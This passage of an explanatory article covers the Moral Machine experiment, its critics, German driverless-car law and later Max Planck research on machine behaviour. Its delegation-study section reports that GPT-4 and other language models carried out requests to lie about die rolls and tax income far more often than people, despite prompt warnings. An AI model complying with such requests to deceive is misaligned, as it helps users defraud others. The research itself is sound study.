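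Better evidence could come from driverless taxis. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) notes that Waymo had a fully autonomous service in San Francisco by 2024. Crash records from such fleets could show how often a car has to choose between victims. To detect a statistical trolley problem, researchers would need injury rates for each kind of road user, ideally before and after a software change. A fall in total injuries would not be enough, because in the example above the total falls while more cyclists die.

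### Is a popular choice a good rule?

Even if the sample were perfect and the questions realistic, the results would not show that cars should do what most people prefer. The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) that the experiment asks the wrong question, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A choice that seems acceptable in one crash may have terrible effects when every car makes it.

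Jaques imagines a supermarket car park where all cars spare children at the expense of the elderly. Children could run around safely, but cars swerving to avoid them would hit old people, who could no longer go shopping like everyone else. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. A rule that cars spare others at the expense of jaywalkers would amount to the death penalty for a minor offence.

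The car park example is exaggerated, because the rule would apply only when a car could not stop, which should almost never happen at that speed. But a weaker version of the objection still holds. The rule would slightly increase the risk to every elderly pedestrian, and the authorities would have approved this because of the pedestrians' age. Jaques and the team are closer on this point than the tone of the paper suggests, since the statistical trolley problem also concerns effects that appear only across many journeys. The objection also does not rule out asking the public. In their third study, Bigman and Gray asked people which car should be on the road, which is a policy question, and most rejected the car that discriminated.

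Jaques also objects to the choice of features. By telling visitors little more than that one person is homeless and another is an executive, the site encourages them to treat status as a reason to save one over the other. Visitors mostly dropped the preference for high status when the sliders let them, which supports this objection. Jaques would rather redesign streets with guardrails, well-placed crossings and clear sightlines, and perhaps leave the remaining cases to chance.

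*The Immoral Machine* (2019) is harsher. It accuses the team of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" and presents the experiment as a plan to find out what the public wants and program cars accordingly. Awad and colleagues had rejected that plan in their paper, writing that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". They argued that people will not buy driverless cars, or tolerate them on the roads, if they find the cars' ethics unacceptable. Awad also told Inside Science that experts need not follow the public, especially when they find its preferences problematic. But the critics had some reason for their reading, because in the same paper the team looks forward to deciding as a community what is right and making sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

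### The German rules and the European report

In 2017, before the Moral Machine results came out, a German government ethics commission published guidelines for driverless cars. Its members included former constitutional judges, ethicists and representatives of religious groups. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, in line with the strongest preference in the Moral Machine. Rule 9 forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues read Rule 9 as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

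Awad and colleagues say that rule 9 clashes with the public's preference for sparing the young. Whether it does depends on how one measures the preference. By Bigman and Gray's method, about 80% of people agree with the rule on age.

The European Commission's expert group, which Bonnefon chaired, published its report in 2020. Its recommendations cover road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility, a much wider range than the two German rules on unavoidable crashes. Bonnefon's role is the clearest link between the team and policymaking. It shows that the Commission valued his expertise, but not that it adopted the preferences of the Moral Machine's visitors.

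### Did the research influence the law?

Rahwan and colleagues make the stronger claim that studies like theirs, in which people respond to technologies that do not yet exist, have informed policy recommendations and "subsequent legislations". Their only source for the legislation is *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022), which discusses a law that Germany passed in July 2021. The law requires driverless cars to have a system for preventing accidents and reducing harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority and may not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

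The source does not support the claim. Kriebitz and colleagues place the law in the tradition of the German ethics commission, whose report came out a year before the Moral Machine's results. They credit the experiment with starting a debate about discrimination by driverless cars, but never say that it shaped the law, and they do not cite the 2020 European report. The ban on weighing personal characteristics also contradicts the preference of the site's visitors, who favoured the young.

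Perhaps Rahwan and colleagues mean only that lawmakers can learn from a study without following the majority of its respondents. But Kriebitz and colleagues provide no evidence that German lawmakers used the team's research even in this way. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that such influence is hard to trace, because technology companies, and sometimes policymakers, do not disclose how they use behavioural research.

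The German law also leaves open some questions from the Moral Machine. According to Kriebitz and colleagues, it does not make clear whether a car may take the number of potential victims into account, or whether jaywalking counts as a personal characteristic. They want public authorities, not car companies, to settle such matters. A survey would be little help with jaywalking, because Bigman and Gray's American participants were almost evenly divided on it.

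## Later work on AI and human behaviour

Rahwan and his colleagues at the centre in Berlin study how machines behave, whereas the Moral Machine collected visitors' judgements about what a machine should do. They also study how people's own behaviour changes once a machine can act for them. The idea behind the centre comes from "Machine behaviour", a paper published in *Nature* in 2019, the year after the Moral Machine results.

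### Machine behaviour

"Machine behaviour", which had 23 authors including Bonnefon and Shariff, proposed studying AI systems with the methods scientists use to study the behaviour of people and animals. Until then, most research on AI had come from the computer scientists who built it. In a November 2026 interview in the Humanistischer Pressedienst (*KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden*), Rahwan said that these scientists do not necessarily have the concepts and tools to study AI's effects on work, learning, hiring or even romance. For example, the engineers who wrote a pricing program may understand every line of it and still not foresee what happens when a rival's program reacts to each of its prices.

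As the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1* explains, the team borrowed its framework from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked four kinds of question about why an animal behaves as it does. The same questions fit the driverless car that keeps a little closer to the bicycle lane than to the trucks:

| Level | General question | For the car near the bicycle lane |
|---|---|---|
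| Mechanism | What produces the behaviour? | Which sensor readings and calculations set its position? |
| Development | How did the machine acquire it? | What driving data did engineers train it on? |
| Function | Which consequences make such machines more or less common? | Do customers prefer cars that stay away from trucks? |
| Evolution | Which past environments and human decisions still affect it? | Did engineers carry the setting over from older software? |

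The comparison with animals is weakest on function. Natural selection has no aims, but a company can keep a harmful behaviour because it is profitable, and a regulator can quickly ban it. The framework also only sorts questions. It is mainly useful as a reminder to researchers that explaining how a program works does not explain why companies adopted it or how it affects the people around it.

The Center for Humans and Machines, one of four research centres at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in June 2026, still focuses mainly on machine behaviour. It hosts a conference on the subject, most recently in May 2026. Its stated aims are broader. According to the institute's *Humans and Machines*, the centre aims to understand, anticipate and shape how AI and digital media disrupt the ways people think, learn, work, play, cooperate and govern.

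### Letting a machine do the cheating

AI systems might corrupt people by setting a bad example, a risk that Köbis and Rahwan examined in *The science of machine behaviour* (2021). They might also corrupt people by following their instructions. People who delegate a task to another person or a machine can profit from a lie without telling it themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether delegation makes people cheat more in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Nils Köbis and Zoe Rahwan led the work, and Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan supervised it.

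Most of the studies used the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty. Participants see a die roll, report the result and receive more money for higher numbers, so they can earn more by lying. Honest reports average 3.5 over many rolls, so if a group's average is much higher, some of its members must have lied.

Some participants reported the die rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes three methods the researchers had participants use to instruct the machine. With explicit rules, participants stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll, so cheating required writing a rule such as "if the die shows two, report six". With training data, they picked one of three sets of reports, each from an earlier player who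 had always been honest, had sometimes cheated or had always reported a six. With goal setting, they chose a point on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Machine with explicit rules | About 75% |
| Machine with chosen training data | About half |
| Machine with a goal | 12–16% |

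Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Köbis and colleagues conclude that people find it easier to ask for dishonesty when they do not have to ask explicitly. The pattern was the same whether delegation was optional or required, so it does not depend on dishonest people choosing to delegate to the machine.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the methods offered different numbers of honest options. If only the accuracy end of the goal scale counts as honest, someone clicking at random would be honest one time in seven (14%), which is about the rate observed. But random clicking would also put only 14% of people at the profit end, and between a third and a half cheated to the fullest extent, so much of the dishonesty was probably deliberate. The choices in the middle of the scale are less clear, since some people may have seen theirs as a sensible compromise and not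 as a request to lie.

These comparisons also do not show that the machine itself made the difference, because they compared delegating to a machine with doing the task oneself, and people might also cheat more through a human assistant. In later studies, participants wrote instructions in their own words for both a large language model and a human agent, in the die-roll task and in a game where they could gain by misreporting their income for tax. Requests to cheat were not always more common when the agent was a machine. This fits the idea that vagueness matters more than the machine, because in plain language people had to ask either agent for what they wanted.

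The human and AI agents differed much more. The researchers recruited separate groups of people to carry out the instructions and paid them a bonus for doing what the writer intended, so refusing to cheat cost them money. People and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the instructions were fully dishonest, such as a request to "please cheat for the maximum", 42% of the people and 93% of the GPT-4 agents complied in the die-roll task. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%.

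Köbis and colleagues suggest that machines comply more because they bear no moral burden for lying, at least not as a person does. A simpler explanation is that developers train language models to follow instructions, and a false report about a die may be too harmless to trigger a refusal. Earlier research found that people's behaviour in the die-roll task predicts real dishonesty such as fare dodging, but those people were reporting their own rolls. The finding doesn't show that a model that will lie about a die would also help with serious fraud, which its developers have probably trained it to refuse.

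The other models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, behaved much like GPT-4, and compliance across all four ranged from 58% to 98%. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to the models people use in late 2026. The findings about rules, training data and goals should remain relevant for longer, because they concern what people ask for rather than how a particular model responds.

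The researchers also tried to stop the cheating by adding warnings. Some generally encouraged ethical behaviour, drawing on the makers' own statements about their models, and others forbade dishonesty in the specific task. They placed the warnings in either the system's standing instructions or the user's message. An explicit ban on cheating in the task, placed in the user's message, worked best, but it usually did not eliminate compliance with requests to cheat. Köbis and colleagues consider such bans neither reliable nor practical on a large scale. A user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one, and a company would have to foresee every kind of cheating to add them all.

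Changing how people give instructions might do more. A tax program that made its users approve each figure would put them closer to the people who wrote explicit rules than to those who set a goal. The institute's account of the study also mentions real systems that seem to have gone wrong through vague profit goals. One ride-sharing company's algorithm moved drivers around to create an artificial shortage and raise fares, and German petrol stations have come under scrutiny for software that seemed to adjust prices in step with nearby competitors. These cases show that a profit goal can produce bad behaviour that nobody asked for. The experiment would lead one to suspect that the managers chose vague goals to keep their consciences clear, but the cases do not establish that.

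### Science fiction science

When Köbis and colleagues began their studies in 2022, few people had an AI system that could file their taxes. The centre counts the work as an example of science fiction science, the team's name for experiments in which people respond to simulations of technologies that do not yet exist. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon set out the method in *Nature* in 2025. It is meant to address the Collingridge dilemma, in which society can most easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time anyone knows its effects, it is entrenched. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of genetically modified food, which met strong public opposition in the 1990s that neither companies nor regulators had expected. Experiments beforehand might have warned them, though the researchers acknowledge that nobody can know whether history would have gone differently.

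In the paper, Rahwan and colleagues describe their own work on driverless cars as science fiction science "in hindsight", because it measured support for hypothetical rules and interest in buying cars that followed them. That description fits the 2015 surveys better than the Moral Machine, which measured neither. The Moral Machine's contribution was its conjoint design, which the team recommends for learning what trade-offs people would accept in a future technology.

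Any laboratory experiment may fail to predict behaviour outside the laboratory. An experiment about the future is also meant to predict behaviour in a world that does not exist and may never exist. Participants may misjudge how they would feel, as people often do even in familiar situations. Researchers may also describe the wrong technology. About twenty years ago, surveys on nanotechnology asked people about tiny devices that would improve their minds, but the field developed differently. Society may also change in the meantime, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

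Rahwan and colleagues recommend more realistic simulations to help participants imagine the future. They rank existing methods by realism, from written descriptions, through pictures, virtual reality and staged encounters, to complete environments such as the Mars Desert Research Station, where volunteers live as if on Mars. The Moral Machine is only one step above a written description. In one staged encounter, researchers secretly controlled a robot "boss" to see whether people would obey it. But a vivid simulation may also lead participants towards the future that the experimenter has in mind.

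No simulation can help if the technology or the society turns out differently from what was simulated. The paper recommends choosing subjects where this is less likely: technologies that already exist at least as small prototypes, effects that appear quickly, and changes that do not transform everything at once. Driverless cars were a good choice by this standard, because many had driven in a US government competition in 2007 and some states allowed tests on public roads by 2015. For AI, it suggests studying narrow uses, such as automated medical triage, instead of simulating a whole civilisation changed by AI.

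This is sensible advice, but it leaves the method least useful where foresight would be most valuable. It is also hard to follow with a technology that changes as fast as AI, because a narrow use can become common before the experiment is published. The paper also does not compare a set of past predictions with what later happened. Rahwan and colleagues say it remains to be seen how successful the simulations are, and warn against giving policymakers a false sense of precision. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 2* is less cautious and lists a "likely increase in tax fraud" through AI agents among the method's successes, although the evidence comes from a game and the increase is still a forecast.

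About a decade ago, members of the team and others studied whether people cooperate with machines that have their own goals, using games in which each player can gain by betraying the other. People were less likely to cooperate with a benevolent machine than with a person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. The question seemed remote then, but it has become more relevant now that many people deal with automated customer service agents that act for a company.

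Awad has applied a similar approach to reproduction in Tinker Tots, an online study of choices in embryo selection. Fertility clinics have only begun to let parents choose or reject particular genetic traits, so most of the choices that worry ethicists are still hypothetical. Rahwan and colleagues use embryo selection to illustrate the limits of experiments, which can measure how acceptable people find it to select an embryo for a trait, but can hardly measure whether people born with a rejected trait would face more stigma a generation later.

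### Learning from machines

The centre also studies what it calls superminds, groups in which people and AI systems learn from each other. In 2026 a team from the centre, the Toulouse School of Economics and Humboldt University in Berlin published an experiment on whether people would keep using a strategy that a machine had discovered. Programs had already found moves in chess and Go that surprised experts, but it was unclear what it takes for such a discovery to become lasting human knowledge.

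*How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution?* (Max Planck Neuroscience, 2026) describes how the team tested this with 1,155 people. Participants tried to earn as many points as possible in a task where the best strategy began with small losses and led to larger gains later. In an invented example, a path that loses 20 points on each of two moves and then gains 100 ends at 60, while one that gains 10 on each of three moves ends at 30. People tend to avoid paths like the first because they start with losses.

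The researchers arranged participants in generations, and each generation could watch successful solutions from the one before. Some groups consisted only of people. Others initially included AI agents that had found the best strategy by practising the task with a learning algorithm. Only one of the 600 people in groups without AI discovered this strategy. In most of the groups with AI, people learned it and passed it on over several generations.

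Levin Brinkmann, who led the study, and his colleagues argue that a machine's discovery can last if people would have trouble finding it themselves, can learn it and can see that it works. The experiment supports this, but the team built the task to meet all three conditions. Points made the better strategy easy to recognise. Outside the laboratory, this is often the hardest condition to meet, because it may take years to see that a new medical treatment or business plan works, and people may give up on it during the early losses.

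### Rahwan on AI in 2026

Rahwan was also on the panel for the 2026 AI100 report, part of a Stanford project that has assessed the state of AI every five years since 2016. In the November interview, he said the 2021 panel had been very positive about AI's prospects but had failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment", when AI became part of everyday life for much of the public.

He attributes AI's faster-than-expected progress to scaling. Researchers used to think that smarter machines would require new scientific ideas, but found that they could get new abilities from existing ideas by using larger neural networks, more data and longer training. This explains the earlier mistake better than it predicts future progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report* that the new panel sees scaling reaching its limits. If so, progress will depend more on new ideas, which are hard to forecast,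 and anyone who expects a slowdown because scaling is reaching its limits could underestimate AI again.

Rahwan thinks people may still be underestimating AI's effect on culture. AI already helps to write novels, poems, legal analyses and United Nations reports, and he says the centre's research finds it influencing how people speak. He compares it to writing, television and the internet, each of which changed how societies store and pass on knowledge, but AI can also produce new ideas. Brinkmann's experiment is a small example of this, although its participants copied a strategy for earning points, which is a long way from a change in a society's values or literature. Rahwan leaves open how AI will affect people's ability to forget, or their communication with later generations.

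The interview also covers the concentration of AI power, which the Max Planck Society's *AI has become a major force shaping our world* lists among its main themes. Rahwan argues that Europe must use what he calls a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into spending more on science. He remains optimistic that AI will speed up scientific discovery. The AI100 report gives some idea of the economic concentration. According to Constantin, the chip maker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the gains in the US stock market in 2025. That figure reflects investors' expectations of one supplier, not control over AI systems. The report's finding that the public has had little say in AI's development is more relevant to the question of control.
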